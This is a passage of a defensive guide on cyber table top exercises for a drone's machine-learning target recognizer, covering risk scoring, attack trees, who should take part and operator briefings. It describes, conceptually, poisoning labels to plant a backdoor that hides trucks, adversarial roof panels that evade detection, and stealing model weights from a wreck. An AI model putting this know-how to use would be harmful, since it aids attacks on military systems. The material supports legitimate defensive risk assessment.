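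| When in the mission timeline | The theft follows a crash at any point in the flight. The harm begins on a later mission, possibly within 30 days, and may continue after the next retraining. |
| Possible system impact | None on the drones still in service. The enemy holds an exact copy of the weights that they carry. |
| Operational impact | The crew sees no change in the recognizer during this mission. On later missions it may rely on a model that the enemy has studied. The loss of the aircraft has its own row. |
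| Linked rows | Enables M4A2V2. The assumptions for M4A2V2 should cite this row, and analysts should review the two together before they set priorities. |

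## Scoring likelihood and mission impact

The three rows for the example recognizer describe attacks but have no scores yet. Most of the scoring happens after the exercise. After the first working meeting, the operational team lead scores each effect for impact, and the opposing force lead scores each attack for likelihood. At the second meeting, the analysts review each row of the table and accept or change both scores.

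### The impact rubric

The Department of War offers this sample scale, which runs from a mission that goes ahead as planned to one that fails:

| Score | Mission impact | Delay to the mission | System performance | Data loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fully mission capable | Less than 5 minutes | Not affected | None |
| 2 | Partial to fully mission capable | 5 to 30 minutes | Marginally affected | Public information |
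| 3 | Partially mission capable | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Partial loss of functions | Controlled unclassified information |
| 4 | Non to partially mission capable | 1 to 2.5 hours | Major loss of functions | Controlled unclassified information or new technology |
| 5 | Non-mission capable | More than 2.5 hours | Severe or total loss of functions | Classified information |

Controlled unclassified information is sensitive but not secret. The department calls the table notional, and a program can change or add columns or leave cells empty. The thresholds need particular care. If the terrorist leader stays at the camp for only 20 minutes, an attack that delays the crew by 25 minutes makes the entire mission fail, but that delay scores a 2 on the sample scale.

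The teams also need a rule for scoring an attack that falls on different rows in different columns. Taking the highest score is the cautious choice. The operational team lead should set the rule early, because the department warns that waiting longer to finalize the scale increases the risk that a team will bias the scores toward a result it already had in mind.

### The likelihood rubric

The likelihood score usually combines an attack's cost (or level of effort) with its chance of success. In the first guidebook, DoD (2019) described the chance of success as the "likelihood of the attack actually working if it was developed and launched". This leaves out whether anyone will launch the attack, and the current guide states explicitly that the score measures neither the adversary's intent nor the probability of an attack.

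This is easy to forget when reading the results, since most people take a "likely" attack to be one they should expect. The department's own formula makes the omission visible:

$$\text{Risk} = f(\text{threat},\ \text{vulnerability},\ \text{impact})$$

Threat covers the attacker's motive, target, access, capabilities and level of effort. Vulnerability covers how easily an attacker can find, penetrate and corrupt a system, how well the attacker can hide the damage, and whether anyone can reverse it. Analysts in a table top exercise normally consider only the level of effort from the threat factors. If a program has dedicated intelligence support, its intelligence experts can join the analysis and may raise or lower the score. Intent also matters later, because the department wants cyber tests to focus on attacks that an adversary has both the capability and the intent to carry out.

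The rubric below is invented for the example. It turns the two criteria into a single score.

| Cost of the attack | Unlikely to work (under 20%) | Could go either way (20 to 70%) | Likely to work (over 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: weeks of work with tools anyone can buy | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium: months of work by specialists | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High: years of work with a government's resources | 1 | 2 | 3 |

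The opposing force lead has to write down the reasoning, and the department does not accept "easy" or "moderate" as an explanation. For the roof panel, the lead could usefully write that the attacker needs a public pretrained model, a large printer and a few weeks of rehearsal, and that nobody knows how well the pattern transfers to the recognizer.

The operational team can then argue for a different score. If the labeling firm explains that a second person has to approve every changed label, the analysts might lower the poisoning attack's score from 3 to 2. They might raise an attack's score if a maintainer mentions that everyone in the hangar shares one password. They should record the reason for each change. These changes are subjective, and the technical briefing has to list the factors behind them.

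The optional access column also accounts for whether the adversary can gain access. Effects are normally scored as if the adversary already has it, so the department reads one point on its sample matrix as an attack that is likely to work *if* the adversary is already on the network. In the example, the column can change only the poisoning score, which depends on a stolen account. The row for the crashed drone already includes reaching the wreck, and the control team has stipulated the crash.

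### Two panels score the example

Imagine that two panels score the three rows with the same documents in front of them. All the scores are invented.

| Attack | Panel A | Panel B | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning through the labeler's account (M4A1V1) | Likelihood 3, impact 5 | Likelihood 2, impact 5 | Panel B uses the access column, because the attacker must first take over the account. |
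| Evasion with the roof panel (M4A2V1) | Likelihood 4, impact 3 | Likelihood 4, impact 5 | Panel A expects an operator to spot the truck in the video within an hour. Panel B expects the leader to leave before that. |
| Extraction from the crashed drone (M8A1V1) | Likelihood 4, impact 1 | Likelihood 4, impact 4 | Panel A looks at delay and performance in this mission. Panel B also looks at data loss and counts the weights as new technology. |

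The department plots such scores on a five-by-five matrix based on Table I-2 of NIST's risk assessment guide, SP 800-30. Impact is on the horizontal axis and likelihood is on the vertical axis. NIST assigns a risk level to each cell, and the department adds colors. The letters show where each panel puts the three attacks.

| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
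| **Likelihood 5** | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| **Likelihood 4** | Very low: extraction (A) | Low | Moderate: evasion (A) | High: extraction (B) | Very high: evasion (B) |
| **Likelihood 3** | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High: poisoning (A) |
| **Likelihood 2** | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate: poisoning (B) |
| **Likelihood 1** | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

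The ranking changes between the two panels. Panel A would tell the program to address poisoning first, then evasion, and to ignore extraction. Panel B ranks evasion first, extraction second and poisoning last. They agree only that evasion ranks above extraction.

The control team could have prevented two of the panels' three disagreements by deciding beforehand whether to use the access column and which impact columns count. The third is about how soon an operator would notice that a truck is missing from the list, which is a factual question that more discussion won't answer.

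The matrix also shows which scoring disagreements can affect the result. Its top two rows are identical, so debating whether the roof panel's likelihood is 4 or 5 can't change its risk rating. Every cell in the first column is "very low", so once Panel A has given the theft an impact of 1, its rating is "very low" whatever its likelihood. Whether the impact is 1 or 2 therefore deserves more discussion than it is likely to get.

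Leaders at a real briefing might not see the disagreement, because the data analyst draws a separate matrix for each group of attacks, often one for each opposing force mission. Poisoning and evasion belong to the mission to deceive, and extraction belongs to the mission to exfiltrate, so the theft and the roof panel may never appear on the same matrix.

### Errors that come as rates

The sample impact scale suits equipment that breaks, such as a display that freezes, because the crew can measure how long the outage lasts. The recognizer already misses some trucks and misses more when somebody paints them, so there is no distinct outage to measure.

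Suppose the recognizer normally misses a truck with probability 0.1 each time the drone looks at it, and a roof panel raises that to 0.4. The drone looks every 10 minutes, and the truck stays for four looks. (These numbers are invented, like all the others in this example.) If each look is independent of the others, the chance that all four miss is

$$0.4^4 = 0.0256$$

or about 2.6 percent. The attack has quadrupled the error rate, but the crew will almost certainly get the truck on its list in time. Now suppose instead that the panel either works against this recognizer or doesn't, and that it fools every look when it works. The chance of a miss on any single look is still 0.4, but after one miss the other three are certain. The chance that all four miss stays at 0.4, which is about 16 times higher.

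The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Write $q$ for the chance of a miss on each look under the conditions of a particular visit. Then

$$P(\text{all four miss}) = \mathbb{E}\big[q^4\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible conditions. Woo and Lee's roof panel worked much better in shade than in direct sun. If $q$ is 0.7 in shade and 0.1 in sun, and the two are equally common, the average miss rate per look is again 0.4, while the chance of four misses is about 12 percent. Four looks within 40 minutes mostly share the same light, so they give the crew less protection than their number suggests.

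A second drone with the same model weights doesn't provide an independent observation. A different kind of sensor, or a person watching the video, is more likely to fail at different times from the first drone.

These effects are hard to score on the impact scale. With independent looks, the typical harm is a delay of 10 or 20 minutes, which scores 2. If the same paint fools every look, there is a 40 percent chance that the mission fails (a 5) and a 60 percent chance that nothing happens (a 1). Averaging these gives 2.6, so a panel might round up to 3 and report the unit as "partially mission capable", even though the mission would either fail or be unaffected.

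A program could add a column for the chance that a military vehicle stays off the list throughout its visit. Using bands invented here for illustration (under 1 percent, 1 to 5, 5 to 20, 20 to 50 and over 50 percent), the three cases above would score 2, 3 and 4. At a likelihood of 4, the matrix would rate them low, moderate and high. A panel that knew only the error rate per look, the figure an engineer is most likely to bring, could not tell which rating applied.

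The new column could lead scorers to count the same doubt twice. The roof panel got a likelihood of 4 partly because nobody knows whether the pattern will work. If the impact score now covers how often the pattern works, the likelihood score should cover only whether the attacker can make the panel and get it onto a truck. That would raise the likelihood to 5, which makes no difference in this row of the matrix but could in another.

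The sample scale has a bigger gap, which is that its three columns don't cover wrong target nominations. If the recognizer labels a family's car as a truck and the crew believes it, the mission suffers no delay and loses no data, and every function appears to work. An analyst who filled in the columns faithfully could therefore score a strike on civilians as a 1. Any program whose model can nominate targets needs a column for wrong nominations, with an entry at level 5.

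### Steps that multiply

Poisoning takes several steps, and each can fail. Suppose the attacker has a 0.3 chance of taking over the account. Given the account, there is a 0.5 chance that the bad labels survive the checks and create a working backdoor. Given the backdoor, there is a 0.8 chance that it hides the truck on the day and nobody notices. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.12$$

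Scores from 1 to 5 can't reproduce this calculation. If each score covers a fifth of the range, so that 1 means up to 20 percent, 2 means up to 40 percent and so on, the three steps score 2, 3 and 4, but the whole chain scores 1. Averaging the steps gives 3 and taking the lowest score gives 2, so both shortcuts overstate the likelihood.

A chain's score cannot be worked out from the scores of its steps, because each score covers a range of chances. Three steps that each score 4 could each have a 61 percent chance of success, which gives the chain a 23 percent chance and a score of 2. They could also each have an 80 percent chance, which gives the chain a 51 percent chance and a score of 3. Scores from the likelihood rubric are even less suitable for multiplying, because they mix the chance of success with the cost. Analysts who lower a score in the access column are therefore using judgment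 rather than calculating the result.

One alternative is to use probabilities from the beginning. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, does this for weapon systems. An attack tree is a diagram with the loss at the top and the attacker's possible actions below it. Where the attacker needs every action, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. In Bryant's invented drone example, the attacker has a 0.01 chance of controlling a device on the aircraft's internal data line and a 0.45 chance of then sending a false navigation message, which gives 0.0045. Where any one of several actions is enough, and they are independent, the formula is

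$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

If the camp tries both the poisoned labels (success probability 0.12) and a roof panel that fools every look (0.4), the probability that at least one attack works is $1 - 0.88 \times 0.6$, or about 0.47.

The numbers at the bottom of the tree are difficult to source, and Bryant prefers to take them from historical data. For insider risk, he starts with 83 confirmed cases of people who passed on information between 1985 and 2017, in a military and civilian workforce of two to three million. He estimates the chance that a given person is such an insider at about one in a million. Even if nine out of ten were never caught, the chance would be one in 100,000, which gives a 0.002 chance that a system with 200 operators has an insider among them.

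Bryant's second choice is a simple statistical model built from experts' answers. In one case, cyber test experts estimated the chance of success for each of 45 combinations of attacker goal, component robustness and engineering process. The resulting model gives a probability of 0.30 for the component in his example. An earlier version with more factors would have needed 720 questions. His last choice is to ask an expert directly for a number, because people tend to be overconfident and inconsistent. He would rather have a range that the expert is 90 percent sure of, such as 1 to 15 percent, than a single figure such as 7 percent.

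The first method mostly fails for the recognizer because there is no record of how often painted trucks have fooled this model, and a count of spies in the defense workforce is weak evidence about the staff of a labeling firm. The second method might work if a program could find enough people who understand both patches and aerial cameras. The tree would calculate precisely, but in practice most of the numbers entered into it would be direct guesses.

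The guesses are still useful because they show what the ranking depends on. Bryant multiplies the probability of success by the share of the mission that the attack destroys, and calls the result expected mission loss. If a missed truck means the whole mission fails, poisoning has an expected loss of 12 percent. The roof panel has an expected loss of 2.6 percent if the four looks are independent and 40 percent if the same paint works every time. The program should therefore settle first whether the looks are independent, because the answer determines which attack ranks higher.

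Bryant also sees an advantage in numerical estimates because test results can contradict them, which isn't possible with a rating of "moderate". If experts give ten attacks a 10 percent chance each and testers succeed with six of them, something was wrong with the estimates. But Bryant's examples are hypothetical, he works for a defense contractor that does this kind of analysis, and he acknowledges that the approach still needs validation on real, complex systems.

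### Whether the matrix is good enough for screening

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known criticism of risk matrices and predates the cyber table top. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases under 10 percent. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

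The department's matrix also has the second problem: it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If each level again covers a fifth of the range, for impact as well as likelihood, a risk with likelihood 0.40 and impact 0.80 falls in the cell for likelihood 2 and impact 4, which NIST rates "low". A risk with 0.41 for both falls in the cell for 3 and 3, which is "moderate". Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 0.32 for the "low" risk and 0.17 for the "moderate" one.

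In Cox's most damaging case, severe risks tend to be rare and frequent ones mild. He takes a two-by-two matrix, with both scales divided at 0.5, and places all the risks on the line where likelihood equals 0.75 minus impact. A risk with 0.375 for both is low on both scales, and its product is 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.65 and impact 0.10 gets a medium rating, but its product is only 0.065. Every medium-rated risk on that line is smaller than every low-rated one, so a manager would do better by choosing at random than by using the matrix. Cyberattacks on weapons may well follow a similar pattern, since the most harmful ones often need the deepest access.

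He also objects that matrices are a poor basis for dividing a budget because they don't show how much risk each fix removes. He adds that different people can give the same risk opposite ratings. The two panels gave opposite ratings for extraction.

Defenders of the matrix usually accept much of this criticism but argue that it serves a more modest purpose. Nijs Jan Duijm, in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015), reviews the known weaknesses but keeps the tool for ranking risks and screening out insignificant ones. He recommends better designs, including diagrams with continuous scales in place of cells. A matrix is also quick to use, and people who would never read an attack tree can understand it. Cox himself did not ask for a ban, only for caution and a clear explanation of the judgments behind each matrix.

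The Department of War's position is closer to that of the people who defend scoring. It concedes that likelihood scores can be subjective and depend heavily on the opposing force's expertise, and it tells programs to plan tests for the areas of greatest concern. A program may also use another method, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws.

The matrix seems reasonable for screening, since a table top has to reduce dozens of attacks to a list that testers can handle, but nobody should use it to set a budget. The more serious screening error is to score an attack too low, because the attack is dropped and nothing later in the process brings it back, whereas an attack scored too high only takes up some testing time before the test exposes the mistake. For attacks on a model, where the scores are especially uncertain, the analysts could record the highest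 score that anyone can justify alongside the agreed one and drop an attack only if both are low. Under that rule, all three of the example's attacks would stay on the list, including the theft that Panel A wanted to drop.

### Scores that go out of date

The cost of an attack is the part of the score that goes out of date fastest, because AI models can increasingly do work that used to take specialists months. Suppose that the length of the longest hacking task a model can reliably complete doubles every four months (an invented rate). After a year it would be eight times as long, and a break-in that once took specialists months might take weeks with tools anyone can buy. In the example's likelihood rubric, that change alone raises an attack's score by one point. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the cyber abilities of advanced models, and its results can help analysts decide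 when to review a score. Analysts should date every cost score, note which tools the attacker is assumed to have, and revisit the break-ins first, since the cost of reaching a crashed drone before its owners do is about the same as it was last year.

The access and knowledge an attack requires change more slowly than its cost. Bitton and colleagues, whose 2021 study extended a tool for mapping attack paths, also used this idea to build a severity score for attacks on machine learning. They describe the attacker by access and knowledge. Their eleven kinds of access range from control of the whole training pipeline to the ability to put an object in front of a camera. Knowledge ranges from knowing everything about the system to, for example, knowing the type of algorithm but not its settings.

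To combine such attributes into a score, they use a technique called the analytic hierarchy process. Security experts compare the attributes two at a time and judge how much more one matters than the other, and the method turns their answers into weights that add up to 1. Suppose experts decide that access matters three times as much as knowledge, and the attack's impact twice as much as access. The weights for knowledge, access and impact are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. (The judgments are invented.) If $r_k$ is an attack's rating on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight, the severity is

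$$S = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Unlike a single number from 1 to 5, the calculation shows which attribute drives an attack's score. It also makes the experts' priorities easy to inspect, but it doesn't correct them. Experts who had commercial services in mind might give too little weight to stolen hardware, so a weapon program would have to ask its own experts. The result is a relative severity, not a probability, so testers can't check it against their success rate as they can with Bryant's estimates.

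A table top can use the categories without the formula. In Bitton and colleagues' terms, the labeler's account gives access to the labeled data, and the roof panel needs only access to what the sensor sees. The test service gives score-based query access, which would become decision-based access if the contractor hid the confidence scores. The crashed drone gives access to the model itself. If the team records the type of access next to the cost in the likelihood column, an analyst who reopens the table two years later can see whether the program has closed off the access or the attack has only become cheaper.

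## Who takes part and what they must know about machine learning

Every score in the analysis table is a judgment. A panel whose members have never trained or attacked a model can still fill in every cell, and its matrix will look as precise as an experienced panel's. Choosing participants therefore deserves as much care as the two rubrics.

### The people on the department's lists

The opposing force usually has four to eight members. The Department of War calls the team's lead the most important role in the exercise, though in an appendix it makes an exception for the notetakers. The lead needs a background in both attacking and defending computer systems, needs experience with earlier table tops, and needs to be good at explaining attacks to operators. For the rest of the team, the department suggests penetration testers, cyber range staff, electronic warfare testers and cryptography specialists,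 among others.

The operational team includes users, maintainers, network defenders and engineers. Other people to consider include experts in anti-tamper, safety, logistics and secure supply chains, and experts in subsystems such as radar, networks and satellite communications.

None of these lists names a data scientist or a machine-learning engineer. The "data analyst" organizes the notes and maintains the analysis table. The nearest match is probably the expert in "scientific test and analysis techniques", who knows how to design experiments and can help structure the exercise. This expert would understand error rates but may never have trained a model. The department treats the role as optional.

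"Subsystem experts" could include a machine-learning engineer, since radar and the others are only examples. The Department of War also advises planners to choose which engineers to invite based on the systems in scope. But the example recognizer is not a separate piece of equipment on the aircraft. It runs on the onboard computer and uses pictures from the camera, each of which already has an expert. A control team working from an equipment diagram could invite those two experts and believe it had covered the recognizer, even though neither knows who labeled the training images.

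The simplest fix is to list the recognizer as a separate subsystem and make one of its engineers a "mandatory" representative. The department wants planners to choose the mandatory representatives early, so that nobody can later dismiss the results because the right people were missing.

That engineer should not also be the only person who proposes attacks on the model. The department lists engineers who insist that their design is invulnerable among the common problems of a table top, and someone who spent two years training a recognizer may be reluctant to look for its weaknesses. Attackers could come from universities. The department already suggests professors and graduate students with relevant cyber certifications, but the control team should also accept a researcher who has spent years fooling image classifiers and has no such certification.

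People with these skills are scarce, and few can spare a week. The Department of War suggests saving the attacks that need a particular expert until that expert is present. At about 20 minutes per attack, the three rows for the recognizer and a few variants would fit into half a day. The control team can keep a list of experts to call when questions come up at other times.

### What practitioners can be expected to know

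Older evidence suggests that a control team's engineers and cyber specialists may not have learned about machine-learning security by themselves. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 of the organizations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. For *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners how they pictured their own systems and the threats to them. The practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. They also tended to think about whole workflows, whereas most academic research concerns a single model.

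The confusion matters in a table top because an engineer asked "Is the recognizer secure?" may sincerely answer by describing firewalls and passwords. The habit of thinking in workflows is more helpful, because an engineer who has it can help the planners find the labeling tool and the pretrained model. Both studies covered industry rather than weapon crews and testers, and they are too old to show what a particular engineer knows in 2026, which the control team can find out by asking.

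The department's training may not teach participants much about machine learning. The Department of War wants the exercise's lead and other key people to take a virtual workshop on the method at its Warfighting Acquisition University. The federal training catalog NICCS describes a workshop in which students learn to think like a hacker, use the wheel of access, play out a wargame in teams and brief the results to leaders. The description doesn't mention machine learning, but a catalog entry is weak evidence of what an instructor covers. The provider can also tailor the workshop, so a program could ask for a scenario that includes a machine learning model.

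### Describing an attack without the technique

The Department of War tells the opposing force to present attacks conceptually, with system diagrams on the screen and without technical notes. Most participants are not cyber specialists, and technical details could distract them from the mission. The presenter should know the technique in depth but does not have to explain it. The details go into the analysis table afterwards.

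This works well for a jammed radio. Operators have probably lost a radio link before, and they know what it sounds like and what the backup is, so one sentence from the presenter is enough.

Hardly anyone has experience of a backdoor. If the presenter says only that someone has tampered with the model, the operators will imagine the failures they know, which are mostly things that stop working or behave erratically. They will then discuss a recognizer that labels vehicles at random, and conclude that the attack is harmless because they would notice it within minutes.

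When the fault is in a model, the presenter can still leave out how the attacker causes it but should describe exactly how the recognizer misbehaves. Operators don't need to hear about mislabeled images or adjusted weights, but they do need to know which vehicles the recognizer gets wrong, whether it makes the same mistake on every look, and whether the other drone makes it too. For example, the presenter might ask, "What if the recognizer left out every truck with a white square on its roof, on both drones, and listed all the others as usual?" An operator needs no more technical knowledge to answer that than to discuss the radio. The presenter can still hold the question until the crew has reacted to a normal-looking screen. Using an invented mark, like the white square, also helps with security, because discussing specific techniques against a system can raise the classification level of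 the discussion.

Comparisons also help, but the presenter should explain their limits. A backdoor is a little like a gate guard bribed to let one car through without recording it. But nobody can question the recognizer, and because all the drones carry the same weights, every drone has the same backdoor.

### What operators should make of the list

Operators need to know how the recognizer fails, what it leaves off their list and how far they can trust the score beside a label, but they don't need to know how training works.

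Suppose the recognizer nominates 90 percent of the trucks and tanks that it sees and wrongly nominates 2 percent of the cars (both figures are invented). If $b$ is the share of trucks and tanks among all the vehicles in view, the chance that a nomination is right is

$$P(\text{truck or tank} \mid \text{nominated}) = \frac{0.9\,b}{0.9\,b + 0.02\,(1-b)}$$

In the camp, where one vehicle in 20 is a truck or tank, an entry on the crew's list has about a 70 percent chance of being correct. On a village road, where one vehicle in 200 is a truck or tank, the chance is about 18 percent. The recognizer, the 0.80 threshold and the look of the entries are the same in both places, so an operator who learned to trust the list over the camp would be badly misled over the village.

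Experience won't necessarily correct this, because the crew sees the recognizer's false alarms but not its misses. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the camp, of which 50 are trucks or tanks. The recognizer lists 45 of these and 19 cars. The crew checks all 64 nominations against the video and finds that 45 were right, but nothing draws its attention to the other five trucks or tanks. If an attacker then hides one more truck from the recognizer, the crew's record changes from 45 right out of 64 to 44 out of 63, or from 70.3 to 69.8 percent, which is too small a change for any crew to detect the attack.

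The department's drone scenario assumes that operators fully trust their system. With a recognizer on board, this assumption weakens the main defense, which is checking the video, because the check only helps if the crew is willing to disagree with the recognizer's list and look for what is missing from it. The assumption is sensible as a worst case, but the operators in the room may forget it. They know the opposing force has come to attack their system, so they will naturally say they would have noticed the missing truck.

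The facilitator can ask crew members when they last overruled a system on a real mission and what made them suspicious. If their answers leave doubt about whether they would follow the list, the analysts can record one impact score for a crew that follows it and another for a crew that watches the video regardless of what it shows.

Too little trust is also a problem. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". An attacker can try to cause disuse. If the camp sets out a dozen decoys, the crew may spend an afternoon rejecting false nominations and then stop reading the list. The row for decoys should include this effect, which may last well after the decoys are gone.

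### Skills for the other roles

The opposing force needs at least one member who has carried out attacks on models, even if only in a laboratory. Someone who has seen a pattern that fooled one detector fail on a closely related one will be more careful about claiming that an attack works. The experience must also match the system, because someone who has only attacked language models may be a poor judge of an attack that uses roof panels.

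This specialist will rarely be the team's lead, who must have served in earlier table tops. But the lead scores the likelihood of every attack after the exercise, including those the lead may understand least. The specialist should therefore draft the reasoning for the rows about the model and be available for the second working meeting. The department already recommends inviting opposing force members to the analysis if they know a high-impact attack best, though it notes that the budget may only cover having them on call.

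Analysts have to be comfortable with error rates, and their most useful habit is to ask which cases a percentage covers. Suppose the contractor tested the recognizer on 10,000 vehicles, including 500 trucks, and reports 98 percent accuracy. The recognizer made 200 errors, and if all of them were missed trucks, it missed 40 percent of the trucks. Analysts should also ask whether errors tend to occur together, though they don't need to model this statistically. If no data scientist is available, the department's optional test-design expert could help.

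The control team has to put questions to the developer, and it needs to recognize an answer that misses the point. These answers are invented but typical:

| Developer's answer | What it leaves open | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is 98 percent accurate." | Which vehicles it gets wrong | How many trucks were in the test, and how many did the model miss? |
| "Everyone on our team has a clearance." | What people outside the team can change | Who else could alter an image or a label before you train on it? |
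| "If something went wrong, we would retrain." | How anyone would find out | Who would notice, from what evidence, and how soon would the drones have new weights? |
| "A person always checks the result." | What happens when there is no result to check | What does the operator see when the model misses a truck? |

The remaining roles need less:

- Maintainers should know that loading new weights can change what the drone does as much as new software can, and they should be able to find out which version each drone carries.
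- Network defenders should know that their tools will not raise an alarm over a wrong label. They should also know who reads the contractor's logs.
- Notetakers should be able to tell training data, weights and input apart. A note that "the attacker corrupts the AI" could describe poisoning, a tampered weights file or a painted truck, and an analyst who reads it three weeks later can't tell which. The department lets notetakers stop the discussion to clear up such points.

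### A sample briefing

The briefing below is an unofficial proposal written for the example recognizer. It should take about 20 minutes with pictures. A good time to give it would be with the system briefings, which the Department of War recommends giving online before the kickoff.

1. **What it does.** The recognizer looks for vehicles in the video. It puts a vehicle on your list if it labels it as a truck or a tank with a score of at least 0.80. You will not see the others on the list.
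2. **Where it came from.** It learned from 100,000 labeled images. Nobody wrote a rule for what a truck looks like, so nobody can find a bad rule by reading the code.
3. **How it fails.** On an ordinary day it misses about one truck in ten on each look, without any warning. All the drones carry the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes.
4. **What the score means.** A higher score usually means that the label is more likely to be right. A score of 0.93 does not mean a 93 percent chance.
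5. **How someone could attack it.** An attacker could plant bad examples before training, change what the camera sees, or steal a copy of the model to practice on.
6. **What you can do.** Use another angle or another kind of sensor, and watch the video. Restarting the drone loads the same weights. Report odd mistakes as possible attacks, and don't just correct the label.

Afterwards, each participant should be able to answer these questions:

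| Question | What a good answer includes |
|---|---|
| The nomination list is empty. What are two possible reasons? | There may be no trucks or tanks, or the recognizer may have missed them. |
| The list shows "truck, 0.93". What else would you want to know? | How often labels with such scores have been right in places like this one, and what the video shows. |
| One drone has missed a truck. Would it help to send another with the same weights? | Probably not much. A different sensor or angle is a better choice. |
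| The weights passed the signature check. What does that tell you about the training data? | Nothing. The contractor may have signed poisoned weights without knowing it. |
| The enemy has copied the weights from a wreck. What changes today, and what may change next month? | Nothing changes in the other drones today. Later disguises may work better. |
| You notice a truck with a strange roof that is not on the list. What do you do? | Tell the crew, look for others like it, and report it as a possible attack. |

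Operators who have just heard the fifth part of the briefing, about planted examples and disguised trucks, will be more suspicious than the unit would be on a real mission, and their answers may make an attack look less harmful than it is. The control team could give operators that part only after they have reacted to the first attack on the model. This removes only some of the bias, because the operators already know they are in a cyber exercise.

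Asking the questions both before and after the briefing takes a few extra minutes and shows whether the briefing worked. The department recommends giving participants numbers to help the notetakers. Participants can write their answers under these numbers, so that nobody has to admit ignorance in front of a superior. If most of the operational team still believes after the briefing that a second drone would solve the problem, the analysts should treat the team's impact estimates with caution.

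### What people learn from tabletop exercises

Researchers have seldom measured how much people learn from exercises of this kind. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, screened 140 papers and reviewed the 14 that dealt with training in computer operations and security. Only three of the 14 discussed assessing participants. Six discussed evaluating the exercise itself, but none of those six reported a specific research method. Organizers mostly held a discussion or asked participants for their views. The review excluded exercises that serve only to test systems, so it covers training more than risk assessment.

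One reviewed study of the mistakes facilitators make with groups distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. In a table top on the recognizer, a facilitator could make an error of commission by revealing the attack too soon, or an error of omission by leaving a wrong idea about the model uncorrected.

More recent studies are larger but have the same weakness. In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) describe 25 exercises with 743 participants, mostly students, which they ran on their own software between October 2024 and March 2026. They observed more engagement and collaboration, and drew their lessons from questionnaires and from discussions among eight instructors. They also summarize a study by Kävrestad and colleagues, who ran six short ransomware exercises for 90 decision-makers. Those participants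 found the exercises valuable but too short, which is little evidence of what they learned.

Vykopal and colleagues found it hard to create an exercise that is valuable for everyone, because even people in the same role differ in what they know. They recommend narrowing the audience. A table top exercise can't do that, because it depends on bringing different kinds of people together. Organizers can instead prepare each group separately, with a short session for operators and a longer one for the opposing force.

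They also found that designers who relied on intuition tended to cover what interested them and miss what the trainees lacked, which is another reason to ask the six questions in advance. They value a facilitator who can bring out disagreement and slow down a premature consensus. Premature consensus is a real danger when one person in the room understands the model and everyone else is inclined to agree.

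### CISA's exercises on AI incidents

The best-known US tabletop exercises on AI security had a different purpose from cyber table tops for weapon systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, ran two of them through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. The first was held in Reston, Virginia, on June 13, 2024. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that more than 50 AI experts from agencies and technology firms took part. Microsoft and Scale AI hosted the two exercises, and CISA counted about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and international partners across both.

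The first exercise lasted four hours and simulated a cybersecurity incident in an AI-enabled system. According to CISA, participants worked through how their organizations would share information and respond together. Friedman (2024), in *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook*, reports that the organizers defined an AI incident broadly. Their definition included threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system and of other systems that it enables or creates. CISA (2025) released the resulting playbook on January 14, 2025. It sets out voluntary processes for sharing information about threats to AI systems.

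Even though many specialists were present, Clayton Romans of CISA told CyberScoop that part of the work was to establish common terms with companies new to the field. Pilots, maintainers and penetration testers will need common terms even more.

Participants in a cyber table top consider dozens of attacks that may never happen and decide which ones deserve a test or a fix. An incident exercise starts later, when somebody already knows that something has gone wrong, and its participants practice whom to call and what to share. This difference matters for the recognizer because a backdoor may never produce an incident that anyone notices, so a program that only rehearsed its response might never be prompted to act on one.

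The two work well together, though. After the table top produces the row for poisoning, the program could use it as the script for a separate exercise of a few hours. In that exercise, the labeling firm calls to report that someone altered a batch of labels four months ago. The participants must then work out who can order the units to switch off the recognizer, which drones carry the affected weights, and whether the firm labeled images for any other program.

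## From the exercise to hands-on tests

At the third working meeting, the analysts decide on a recommendation for each attack. The Department of War sorts recommendations into four kinds and illustrates them with its drone unit. The last column is a proposal for applying them to the example recognizer.

| Recommendation | The department's drone example | Example recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Find out whether malware on a maintenance laptop can alter the data stored on the drone. | Find out whether a roof panel keeps a truck off the nomination list. |
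| Accept or hold | Live with the risk that a fake email or website tricks an operator into revealing a password. | Live with poisoning that lowers accuracy for all vehicles, because the contractor's approval test would probably reveal it. |
| Mitigate | Install protection against false GPS signals, and a second means of navigation. | Encrypt the weights file on the drone and the laptop. |
| Analyze further | Study whether an attacker could move from the onboard computer to the navigation system, and check again after planned changes. | Ask the supplier of the pretrained model what it trained the model on. |

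The department allows "accept or hold" for a risk that is low, unknown or impossible to mitigate, and almost every risk to a model starts out unknown. A panel without a machine-learning specialist could put all its hard questions on hold, where they would look the same as the harmless ones. The analysts should write down which of the three reasons applies and when they will review the risk.

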